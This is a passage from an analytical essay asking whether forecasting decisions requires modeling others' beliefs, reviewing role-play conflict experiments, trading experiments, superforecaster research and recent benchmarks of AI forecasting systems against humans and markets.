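| Assumes the leader knows the war will go badly | 5% | 0.273 |
| Knows nothing and says 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| Counts how often similar leaders attacked | 30% | 0.210 |
| Allows a one-in-three chance that the leader is mistaken | 30% | 0.210 |

The forecaster with the wrong model of the leader's beliefs does worse than one who knows nothing. The forecaster who allows for the leader being mistaken gets the right answer, but so does the one who only counts. Modeling beliefs would do better than counting only with some evidence about which leaders were mistaken, such as what their advisers dared to tell them.

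The American success is also weak evidence that theory of mind helps forecasters. Russia was visibly massing troops, and the United States had information about its plans. A war plan partly records what a leader intends, so reading one requires much less inference than working out from speeches and interests whether he will attack. American analysts may have understood Putin better than French ones did, or they may have had better information or trusted it more.

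### Judging forecasters by famous cases

People remember Cuba because the estimate was wrong and the stakes were enormous. Kent says that hundreds of other estimates correctly predicted how foreign governments would behave, but he gives no tally. His office produced 50 to 80 estimates a year. If each made one main prediction and 90% of those were right, the analysts would have been wrong five to eight times a year, and critics would write about the worst errors. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that critics may have generalized from a few such cases, but that nobody could tell because the intelligence agencies did not systematically assess their accuracy.

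Successes can be just as unrepresentative. Bueno de Mesquita's supporters cite his forecast about Iran, while the critic who checked that story cites a February 2011 interview in which Bueno de Mesquita said unrest was unlikely to spread to oil-rich countries such as Libya. Neither example shows how often his forecasts are right.

To find out whether modeling beliefs helps at turning points, researchers would need to collect forecasts of every crisis in some category, including those that came to nothing, and compare their accuracy with that of base rates. Both methods might do badly. *Limits of Prediction* (2019), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that even the most experienced analysts are reduced to "throwing darts" when they forecast a break from the norm.

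Scoring intelligence forecasts is also difficult because governments act on them. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, notes that agencies judge analysis by its accuracy and by whether it made a difference to a decision-maker, among other standards. These two standards can conflict. The United States publicized its warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine partly in the hope of deterring Putin. If he had called off the invasion as a result, the warnings would have achieved that aim but received a poor Brier score, because the event they forecast would not have happened.

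## Experiments on human forecasters in conflicts and markets

Unlike famous cases, experiments can show how often it helps to see a conflict through the other side's eyes, because researchers can give many people the same conflicts and compare different ways of thinking about them. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, asked students to think about how each party in a real conflict would see the situation, and then to predict what the parties decided. Across nine conflicts, 103 novices were right 33% of the time, and the study's experts, 27 naval postgraduate students, were right 31% of the time. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time. When groups of novices instead role-played the people in a conflict and interacted with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

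Role thinking resembles what Sherman Kent urged his analysts to do and what, according to step 3, an accurate forecaster must do. The novices made 107 role-thinking forecasts. If these were independent, the novices' long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 42%, but many concerned the same conflict, so the true range is wider. Role thinking may therefore help a little, but it is very unlikely to help as much as acting out the conflict did.

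### Acting out a conflict

The 2011 study continued a series of experiments on this kind of role-play, which Green calls simulated interaction. In the experiments Green ran himself, reported in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), each student received one role, such as finance director or union negotiator, and read it before reading about the conflict. The students put on name badges, met in groups and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. Each group's decision counted as one forecast. In *Role Playing* (2001), Armstrong calculates a probability from the share of sessions that end in a given decision. If four out of five end in a strike, the forecast is an 80% chance of a strike.

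One of the conflicts dates from 1975, when Syria began filling the reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow of water to Iraq. Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, troops massed on the border, and Saudi Arabia called the two governments together. Forecasters read a disguised account and chose between three outcomes: Iraq declares war, Iraq bombs the dam, or Syria releases more water. In the actual conflict, Syria released more water. Students who only read the account chose the correct outcome 51% of the time, while nine of the ten groups who acted out the conflict got it right.

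Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, asked each expert to list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each one was, and say which of the possible decisions it pointed to. The researchers then used the outcome of the most similar conflict as the forecast. The table combines their results with those from *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005), which used the same eight conflicts.

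| Percentage of forecasts that were right | Guessing | Students who only read | Game theorists | Structured analogies | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists occupy a gallery to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
| Football players threaten to strike | 25 | 13 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
| Manufacturer asks supermarkets to sell appliances | 33 | 15 | 23 | 50 | 75 |
| Hostile takeover of a phone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
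| Steelmaker considers new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
| Syria and Iraq dispute water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 46 | 62 |

Game theorists study how people choose when the result depends on what others choose, yet their forecasts were on average no more accurate than those of students who had only read the descriptions. This surprised people. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong had asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected the forecasts to be, and the median answers were 50% for game theorists and 40% for simulated interaction. Game theorists who had more experience or spent more time were no more accurate. However, Green found no evidence that they had built formal models, so his experiments don't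 show how well game theory itself can forecast.

The game theorists did much better on a conflict that Green later left out because its parties never met. The board of a drug company had to decide what to do about one of its products, and the consumers who stood to be harmed were absent. Game theorists, using a simple theory of what people want, were right 84% of the time, compared with 76% for role-players and 34% for people who only read the description and relied on intuition. Green suggests that the theory worked because the board did act as self-interested decision-makers, with no other party to negotiate with.

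Structured analogies raised experts' accuracy from 32% to 46%, almost half the improvement that simulated interaction achieved. The method resembles using a base rate drawn from very few cases. Experts may think about motives when they judge which conflicts are similar, but the forecast comes from how those conflicts turned out. In the 22 cases where experts' predictions contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time, and the analogies would have been right 45% of the time. When an expert could think of at least two similar conflicts and had direct experience of the closest one, accuracy reached 60%, though on only 23 forecasts.

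### Why acting might beat thinking

Armstrong's explanation is that conflicts consist of chains of reactions. Party A makes a proposal, B responds, A responds to that, and so on until they reach a decision. A forecaster who predicts each of four moves with 75% accuracy gets the whole chain right only 32% of the time (0.75⁴). She predicts the final decision correctly more often than that, because different chains can end in the same decision, but her errors about each reaction still add up. Role-players don't have to predict a chain because they only react to the move the other side has just made.

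Taking a role also changes how people see the facts. Armstrong cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which 47 pairs of people learned which side they were on before reading about a legal case, and 47 pairs learned it afterwards. The two groups reached different outcomes. Someone who calmly considers both sides doesn't acquire either side's bias, and so may fail to predict decisions that result from it. This would explain why, as Armstrong reports, it doesn't help to tell people to think like their opponent or to give them information about everyone's roles.

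Role-play also uses more people for each forecast. The 158 role-play forecasts in Green's 2002 article took 933 participants, about six per forecast, while most of the other forecasters worked alone. Part of role-play's advantage could therefore come from discussion rather than from the roles, though experts who discussed their analogies were no more accurate than those who didn't. To test this directly, researchers could have groups of the same size discuss a conflict for an hour without playing roles.

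These results complicate both sides' arguments about step 3. The players may well have used theory of mind on each other, but the forecaster who ran the sessions could count their decisions without asking what any negotiator believed, much as an engineer can measure the drag on a model car in a wind tunnel without solving the equations for the air. The players also did not need to know how Syrian officials thought. Armstrong suggests running some sessions in which people act as they themselves would in that position, so that they can use their own reactions instead of a theory about somebody else's.

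A defender of step 3 could reply that the role-playing group is an explicit model of the parties, with a player for each, and that the failure of role thinking shows only that people can't run such a model in their heads. But the group would model people in a certain position rather than particular people. Armstrong found little evidence that it matters who plays each role, and students did well playing football club owners, steel executives and Arab governments. If strangers can stand in for the real decision-makers, the forecast doesn't depend much on anyone's private beliefs, and opponent modeling may add little.

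Simulated interaction could also help someone choose a move. The insurance company in *Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong, 2002), which offered football players insurance against a strike, was a bystander and only needed to know how likely a strike was. To help Badenoch choose, her advisers could run ten sessions in which she announces a pact with Reform and ten in which she does not. Since they would set the move themselves, the comparison would avoid the bias in records of past pacts. But Green scored his role-plays only against what happened, so his results don't show how accurate role-plays are for moves that nobody made.

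### How far the conflict results reach

Simulated interaction was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen by luck once in 256 tries if the two methods were equally good. But the conflicts may be unusual. On the artists' protest, only 5% of students who read the description chose the right answer, when picking at random would have given 17%. Such a result would be expected if researchers choose conflicts that ended surprisingly, a bias Armstrong warns about. Green checked for it by comparing the four conflicts that game theorists found easiest with the four they found hardest, and simulated interaction reduced errors by similar amounts, 49% and 45%. That is reassuring, but all eight conflicts were interesting enough for somebody to write about, which isn't true of most conflicts.

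The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier than real forecasting. Green wrote most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts were over, whereas a government facing a new crisis has to think of the possibilities itself. Some answers were partly right. When five people rated from 0 to 10 how useful each answer would have been, answers from simulated interaction averaged 6.6, those from game theorists 4.3, and random choices 4.1.

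In 2005, Green could find no research other than his own and Armstrong's that compared the accuracy of reasonable methods for forecasting decisions in conflicts. Other researchers have since studied related methods for different problems, such as forecasting the success of megaprojects, but there seems to be no independent replication of the conflict experiments. A replication would be most convincing if it used dozens of current disputes, chosen by a fixed rule, and recorded the forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. Such a study would once have been expensive, but language models can now play the roles of the disputing parties.

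The advantage may also disappear when many parties are involved and somebody has already measured their views. Since 1908, students at Washington and Lee University have held mock conventions to predict whom the party out of power will nominate for president. Armstrong compared them with opinion polls taken at about the same time. The conventions and the polls were each right eight times out of 12.

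### Reading minds in a market

Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts (2010), in *Exploring the Nature of “Trader Intuition”*, studied whether people use theory of mind to detect that some traders in a market know things that others don't. They used recordings of an experimental market in a stock worth 25 cents on average. In some sessions, insiders had received a hint about what the stock would actually pay, and their trades tended to push the price toward it.

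The researchers replayed four sessions with insiders to 43 new participants, stopping every few seconds. At half of the stops, participants predicted whether the next trade would be at a higher price, a lower price or the same price. They also took two tests of theory of mind. In the eye test, they saw photographs of people's eyes and picked the word that best described what each person was thinking or feeling, such as "uneasy" over "apologetic", "friendly" or "dispirited". The other test used a film of geometric shapes whose movements are easier to predict if the viewer treats the shapes as having intentions. A seven-question quiz measured mathematical skill.

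People who scored higher on the tests of theory of mind were better at predicting prices. The correlation with the eye test was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), which for 43 people means it was about 0.3. The correlation with the mathematics quiz was not significant (p > 0.20), so it was probably below about 0.2, but a sample this small cannot distinguish 0.3 from 0.2. The quiz was also short and included trick questions, so it may have measured mathematical skill poorly, which would weaken the correlation even if the skill mattered. The experiment gives some evidence that people with better theory of mind make better predictions, but very little that theory of mind matters more than mathematics.

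In their *Internet Appendix for ‘Exploring the Nature of “Trader Intuition”’*, Bruguier and colleagues report supporting evidence from brain scans of another 18 people who watched the recordings. When insiders were present, larger price movements produced more activity in regions that other studies have linked to theory of mind. Regions linked to arithmetic and formal reasoning showed no such difference. The theory of mind regions also have other functions, and the appendix mentions alternative explanations for some of the activity, such as a sense of greater risk.

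Even if people read these markets by thinking about insiders, they might not have to. Bruguier and colleagues also found that when insiders were trading, large price changes tended to follow other large ones, and they suggest that this pattern may help investors read the market. A forecaster could use it to tell when insiders are likely to be present, without thinking about what any of them knows or wants.

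### When reading intentions loses money

*In the Mind of the Market* (De Martino, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2013) describes a situation in which thinking about other traders seems to do harm. The researchers scanned the brains of 21 people who traded an asset that paid an average of 24 cents in each of 15 periods and was worthless afterwards. The asset was worth $3.60 at the start (15 × $0.24) and $1.44 by period ten, when six payments were left. Anyone who paid $4 for it in period ten could profit only by selling it to somebody who would pay even more, as in Keynes's newspaper competition. Participants traded at prices recorded in six earlier markets. The price stayed close to the asset's value in three of them and rose far above it in the other three.

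Participants who paid further above the asset's value earned less, but only in the markets with bubbles. During bubbles, a brain region associated with thinking about other people's intentions also became more closely coupled with a region that represents value. De Martino and colleagues conclude that traders' inferences about other people's intentions made the asset seem more valuable.

The experiment links eye-test scores to brain activity, and brain activity to losses, which is only indirect evidence that people with better theory of mind lose more money. Fourteen of the participants later took the eye test, and those with higher scores had a stronger signal during bubbles in the brain region linked to intentions (a correlation of 0.57). However, the strength of that signal did not predict who would overpay. A separate analysis found that the region's response to irregular bursts of buying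 and selling orders did predict this.

Hefti, Heinke and Schneider (2024), in *Mental Capabilities, Heterogeneous Trading Behaviour and Performance in an Experimental Asset Market*, offer a way to reconcile the two findings. They argue that traders need theory of mind to interpret changes in price, which result from other people's decisions, and analytical skill to interpret changes in what the asset is really worth. In a simple version of their model,

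change in a trader's valuation = M × change in price + A × change in real value

where M is the trader's skill at reading intentions and A is analytical skill. The table assumes that a strong skill counts as 1 and a weak one as 0.2. The real value falls by 24 cents each period, while the price rises by 30 cents a period during the bubble and falls by 30 cents a period after it.

| Trader | M | A | Change during the bubble, in cents | Change after the peak, in cents |
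|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong in both | 1 | 1 | +6 | −54 |
| Strong only in analysis | 0.2 | 1 | −18 | −30 |
| Strong only in reading intentions | 1 | 0.2 | +25 | −35 |
| Weak in both | 0.2 | 0.2 | +1 | −11 |

During the bubble, people who are good only at reading intentions raise their valuations most, so they buy from the analysts, whose valuations are falling. After the peak, people with both skills lower their valuations fastest and sell to those with neither. The model predicts that traders with both skills earn the most, and that those who can read intentions but not analyze value lose the most, even more than those with neither skill.

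Hefti and colleagues tested this by measuring people's analytical skill and their ability to read intentions before they traded. They report that all four groups behaved differently, as the model predicted. If they had ignored analytical skill, reading intentions would have seemed to have no effect on performance. They think this may explain why some earlier studies found no effect.

Profit is an imperfect measure of forecasting accuracy, however. Someone who buys during a bubble may correctly predict that the price will rise for three more periods and still lose everything by selling one period too late. Only Bruguier and colleagues scored predictions directly, and their participants watched the market without trading in it. The two trading experiments show that theory of mind can lead people to make worse decisions, but it could still improve their forecasts.

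### What accurate forecasters have in common

The largest study of individual differences in political forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers used to identify the superforecasters. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. The questions were about world politics and economics, so many of the answers depended on what leaders would decide.

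The more accurate forecasters did better on tests of reasoning, such as finding the rule behind a series of patterns. They also knew more about politics, were more open-minded, and spent longer on the questions. The strongest predictor was how often they updated their forecasts. The project also randomly assigned people to receive training in probabilistic reasoning or to work in teams, and both improved accuracy. Random assignment makes the effect of training and teamwork much clearer than the effect of frequent updating, since people who update often may simply be more motivated.

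None of these measures is a test of theory of mind. Open-mindedness, as the project measured it, is a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, which someone could have while being poor at guessing what others think. A person who updates often may be following a leader's changing intentions or just reading the news. The project came closest in a later version of its training, which Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) describe in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*. The training taught forecasters to find out what the powerful players want, but also to use base rates and average different estimates, so an improvement from the whole course can't be credited to thinking about players' aims.

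The study therefore doesn't show whether superforecasters are unusually good at theory of mind. It does show that researchers can predict part of people's accuracy without measuring that skill. A theory-of-mind test would be easy to add, though the eye test would be a strange choice, because political forecasters seldom see the eyes of the people whose actions they forecast. Researchers could use a more relevant test by asking forecasters to predict what other people believe and then checking the answers.

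### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to use such predictions to make a group more accurate. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting answers by confidence doesn't fix the majority's error, since people who are wrong can be just as confident as those who are right.

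The method also has people predict what percentage of others will say "yes." People who think Philadelphia is the capital expect most others to agree. People who know about Harrisburg also expect most others to say "yes," because they know the mistake is easy to make. Almost everyone therefore predicts a large majority for "yes." The actual majority is smaller, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the method picks "no."

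The reason this works is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 65% would say yes if it were not. Before answering, they consider the two cases equally likely. By Bayes' rule, someone who leans toward yes then gives a 58% chance that it is the capital, and someone who leans toward no gives 22%. Their predictions of the yes vote are

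Yes voters: 0.58 × 90% + 0.42 × 65% = 79.5%
No voters: 0.22 × 90% + 0.78 × 65% = 70.6%

It is not the capital, so 65% say yes, while the average prediction is 76.4%. Every prediction lies between 65%, the yes vote if it is not the capital, and 90%, the yes vote if it is, because each person allows for both possibilities. The yes vote is therefore lower than the average prediction when the answer is no, and higher when the answer is yes. Prelec and colleagues prove a general version of this result for people who reason this way. Across 490 questions on subjects such as state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and artwork prices, their method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

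This is clear evidence that information about what people think others believe can improve a group's answers, even to a question that has nothing to do with minds. But whoever combines the answers doesn't have to infer those beliefs, because the votes and predictions already record them. The people answering do think about others, and the method needs some of their predictions to be wrong. If everyone had correctly predicted that 65% would say yes, neither answer would have been surprisingly popular, and the method couldn't have chosen between them. Most of the evidence for the method comes from questions that already had answers, not from forecasts.

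### What a correlation can show

A correlation between theory of mind and forecasting accuracy is evidence that one helps the other, or that both depend on something else, such as attention. It can't show that accurate forecasting requires theory of mind. With a correlation of 0.3, the person with the lower score on the eye test is still the better predictor of the market in about 40% of pairs.

Finding no correlation would not show that theory of mind is unnecessary for forecasting either. Driving requires eyesight, but among people who have passed the eye test for a license, sharper vision may not mean fewer crashes. Similarly, nearly all healthy adults can recognize when someone else holds a false belief, so if forecasting required only that much theory of mind, nearly everyone in these experiments would have had enough.

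To test whether forecasting requires theory of mind, researchers would have to remove it, or the information it works on, and see whether accuracy falls. In the market experiment, they could show some people the same sequence of prices but tell them a machine generated it. In the conflict experiments, they could delete the parties' aims from the descriptions and leave only their moves. If accuracy fell, that would show that people rely on theory of mind for these tasks, but not that the tasks require it. People may use it only because it is the best method they have.

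To test whether predicting the market's prices requires theory of mind, researchers could fit a computer program to the size and timing of past price changes, without giving it any information about traders. The program would then predict the next trade at the same points where the 43 participants did. If it matched the best of them, predicting those prices would not require theory of mind, even if the participants had used it.

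## How AI systems forecast human events

Researchers can test step 3 on AI forecasters by removing part of a system and running it again on the same questions, which they can't do with people. Most of these systems combine a general-purpose language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, with a search tool and a method for merging several forecasts. The best systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on tournament questions.

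### Level with the best humans

ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about recorded numbers, for example, whether a share price or a count of violent incidents will rise. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and often concern one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that a system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Overall, the difference between that system and the superforecasters could easily be luck (p = 0.41), as could the differences for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16).

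In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although they normally work in teams and update often. The AI systems have since answered newer questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores statistically for the difficulty of each set. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in how they compare with AI, but its description of the comparison is accurate.

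The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem by giving AI bots and ten professional forecasters the same new questions. The professionals can see each other's forecasts and discuss them, and the bots can't see any of this. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(b / p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. The last column of the table converts each average score into a probability. It shows what the bots would have given the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 50%.

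| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The spring figure comes from 99 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 (Wilson 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). The professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The teams were closer still in the newest results (p = 0.935), although the four best individual forecasters were all human (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

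Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they held five of the top ten places, including first, in August 2026. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. The remaining challenges he lists include conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Badenoch's question about a pact is also conditional, so a bot that matches the professionals in a tournament may still advise her poorly.

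### From question to probability

Metaculus runs its own bots with a published prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt contains the question, the rules for settling it and a summary of recent news. It tells the model to write down:

- how much time is left
- what the outcome would be if nothing changed
- a scenario that leads to "no"
- a scenario that leads to "yes"

It also reminds the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. The model then gives a probability. Each bot repeats the whole process five times and combines the answers.

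For the question about Burnham, the status quo is that he doesn't call an election by June. He might keep his majority and govern until 2029 (the "no" scenario), or use Labour's poll lead to seek a mandate in the spring (the "yes" scenario). The prompt contains no question about what Burnham or anyone else believes or wants.

The model may still take Burnham's beliefs into account. To write a plausible story in which he calls an early election, it may need some idea of why he would want one. It could also model his aims implicitly. The prompt shows only that a language model can forecast fairly well without being told to consider beliefs. In spring 2026, the best bot using this simple design came 18th out of 173.

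More successful bots mostly do more research and combine more forecasts. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news on each, and discards results that are old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability. The winner of the spring tournament ran several kinds of research at once and combined the results of multiple runs.

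Looking up information clearly helps AI systems forecast events. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 230 past events from Polymarket, a prediction market, with and without access to news from before each forecast date. Search and other tools improved all 12 models' Brier scores, a measure of forecast accuracy. Extra reasoning seems to help too. Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard version and one that reasoned for longer, and the longer-reasoning version did better for all eight. This doesn't show which kind of reasoning helps, because the extra reasoning might be about the motives of the people involved or about the rules of the question.

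Combining forecasts helps for a mathematical reason. If several runs answer the same question, then under the Brier score

average score of the runs = score of their average forecast + variance of the forecasts

When forecasts are scored by squared error, the average of several runs' forecasts never scores worse than the runs do on average. The difference between the two scores is the variance of the runs' forecasts, which can't be negative. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives an example in which five runs forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Their average was 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The site didn't show the name, so the average forecast had a squared error of about 0.32, while the runs' squared errors averaged about 0.36. But averaging can't correct a mistake that most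 of the runs share. One run did much better with a forecast of 28%, because it inferred that somebody would have to redraw the site's maps by hand.

### Whose beliefs are in the belief state?

The beliefs in Murphy's title are the forecasting system's own, not those of the people whose actions it forecasts. At each step of its research, the system updates a record of its current probability, its confidence, the evidence for and against, and the questions still to be answered. For Burnham, the record might contain a probability of 12%, low confidence, and his denials as evidence against an election, but it has no entry for what he thinks.

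Murphy tested whether the record helped by removing it. Scores are on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. Keeping the record raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.4, which could be chance. Murphy doesn't know why the record helped only the Gemini models, but suggests that it may have made their forecasts steadier from run to run or led to better searches.

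Ye and colleagues tested a similar method, a "belief notebook" in which a model summarizes its assessment of an event to use when it next forecasts that event. The notebook improved Brier scores for six of the 12 models and worsened them for the other six, but it cut the cost of research by 8% to 33% for the five proprietary models.

These experiments test note-taking and don't directly test theory of mind, but their design could be adapted to do so. Researchers could give the system a page for recording what each decision-maker believes and wants, then compare its forecasts with those made using an equally long page for other notes. If only the first page improved forecasts, that would be evidence that explicitly modeling beliefs helps. If neither page made a difference, theory of mind might be unnecessary for these questions, or the model might already be using it without the page.

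### Borrowing the market's judgment

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see a recent market price, which reflects other people's judgment. Some traders may have studied Burnham's speeches, and others may know people in his office. Their inferences about him affect the price when they trade. A system that copies the price uses those inferences without making any of its own.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much the market price helps models forecast. The institute runs its own baseline models with and without the price. These models lack the tools of the tournament systems. The table gives their scores on market questions in August 2026, adjusted for question difficulty.

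| Forecaster | Brier Index (higher is better) | Equivalent Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Submits the price unchanged | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The baseline models did little better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the market price. They did much better when they had it, but would have done better still by copying it, because the reasoning they added made their forecasts less accurate on average.

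Of the 527 tournament entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Considered alone, each beat the market by more than luck would easily explain (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that considering them alone is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

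The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. So both they and Cassi's system started from other people's judgment and seem to have improved on it. A forecaster can improve on a price by understanding a politician better than the traders do, but also by noticing that the price is ten days old or by averaging it with other estimates. A forecast close to the price wasn't necessarily copied from it, since two forecasters can reach the same answer independently.

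A test by the *Financial Times* shows how hard it is to separate an AI's judgment from the market's. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper compared an AI system with the market on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024 and found them equally accurate. These decisions seem like a good place to look for theory of mind because a small committee makes them, but the system's explanation for one forecast described heavy reliance on trackers of market prices. Good Judgment adds that in September 2025 its superforecasters were certain of a cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s and the AI's forecast was below 90% for a time. The superforecasters were right, but raising a correct forecast from 90% to 100% on a single question improves the Brier score by only 0.01.

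Language models can forecast without seeing a market price if they have good information. Ye and colleagues never showed their models the market's probabilities. Many of their questions had more than two possible answers, so they added up the squared errors across all the answers to each question. Their scores are therefore not comparable with those above.

| Forecaster | Brier score over all possible answers (lower is better) |
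|---|---|
| Gives every answer the same probability | 0.771 |
| Best model without tools | 0.650 |
| Best model with tools | 0.554 |
| Best model with tools and notebook | 0.546 |
| Market | 0.498 |

The best model achieved about 44% of the market's improvement over guessing when it did no research, and about 82% when it had tools and the notebook. Every model still did worse than the market, although traders may have had information that wasn't in the news archive. The true gap may be larger, because the test left out events where traders were already nearly certain of the right answer.

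This is better evidence of independent forecasting than a high score on ForecastBench. But the models may still have relied partly on human judgment, since news articles quote polls, analysts and betting odds. Researchers could test how much by deleting every sentence that reports someone's forecast or opinion and measuring how far the scores fall.

Market prices can leave forecasting systems little room for improvement. On 200 market questions from late 2025, submitting the price unchanged scored 81.5 on the Brier Index, and Murphy's system scored 83.8. A 2.3-point difference on so few questions could be luck. Submitting the price scored lower in Dominus's larger set because the questions were different. Half of the market questions in that set had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where even a perfect understanding of the people involved would seldom change the forecast much.

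### When one person decides

If AI forecasters lack theory of mind, they should do worst when the outcome depends on one leader's choice and better on aggregates such as inflation, where individual decisions partly cancel out. But the main tournaments group their questions by other criteria, ForecastBench by source and Metaculus by format.

Those groupings provide only weak evidence. In the spring Metaculus tournament, the bot team scored 3.5 points above the professionals on numerical questions, such as the average price of gasoline, and 2.5 points below them on yes-or-no questions, which are more often about decisions. Wilson warns that the samples are too small to support a firm conclusion. In Murphy's tests, every method performed at chance on share prices, which are aggregates, and did well on questions about conflict, because many were about tenfold jumps in violence that almost never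 happen. Raw scores therefore mostly reflect how predictable a subject is. A fair comparison between leaders' choices and aggregates would measure how much the AI improves on a simple baseline for each.

The most direct evidence about leaders comes from *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI systems on 1,417 questions from October 2025. The systems were given a frozen collection of web pages so that they could do research as if the outcomes were still unknown. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a Brier score of 0.131. The researchers also built a more accurate forecaster, which scored 0.119 on a slightly smaller set of questions.

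Expert human forecasters then read 130 of Opus's forecasts, chosen because they were among its least accurate or had fallen furthest behind the better forecaster. The experts found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24 of them. Some were errors of forecasting technique, such as sticking to a base rate after the process behind it had changed. In most of the others, Opus misjudged what political and business leaders wanted, or whether they would do what they said.

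One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a new national strike by the end of 2025. They were already on a two-week warning strike, and their union's president said the next one "will be total and there will be no going back." Opus forecast 72%. It had read that the union would meet again before deciding, but left this out of its final reasoning. The better forecaster gave 30%, and the union reached an agreement with the government. The forecasts scored 0.52 and 0.09 respectively.

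Liptay and colleagues conclude that Opus mistook a bargaining position for a commitment, which is a failure to understand what the speaker intended. But a forecaster could have avoided the error by using past records, without theory of mind. The better forecaster also noted two facts from such records: the union usually gives the government several weeks after a warning strike, and Nigerian universities close for Christmas.

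The second case is stronger evidence for step 3. Brazil's lower house had repeatedly scheduled a vote on a bill about recycling and reuse without holding it, so Opus gave the bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year. Its forecast didn't account for the fact that the government might want the bill passed before Brazil hosted COP30, the United Nations climate summit. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened. The better forecaster had accounted for this incentive and gave 70%. In a second run, Opus found information about the summit but still gave only 35%, so missing facts don't fully explain its low forecast. The past delays made passage look unlikely, and considering what the government wanted would have corrected for that.

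These cases show that misjudging leaders makes AI forecasts somewhat less accurate, but not that it is AI forecasters' main weakness. The forecasts the experts read were among Opus's worst, and more than 80% of them still had no serious strategic error. The questions also leaned toward politics and policy, which gives a system more chances to misjudge a leader.

Liptay and colleagues also had a language model rank ten considerations by how much each forecaster emphasized them in its written explanations. The table shows how often three of these considerations ranked in the top three.

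| | Better forecaster | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Powerful players | 43% | 34% | 37% | 16% |
| Base rates | 39% | 34% | 37% | 24% |
| How the forecast could be wrong | 38% | 10% | 4% | 7% |

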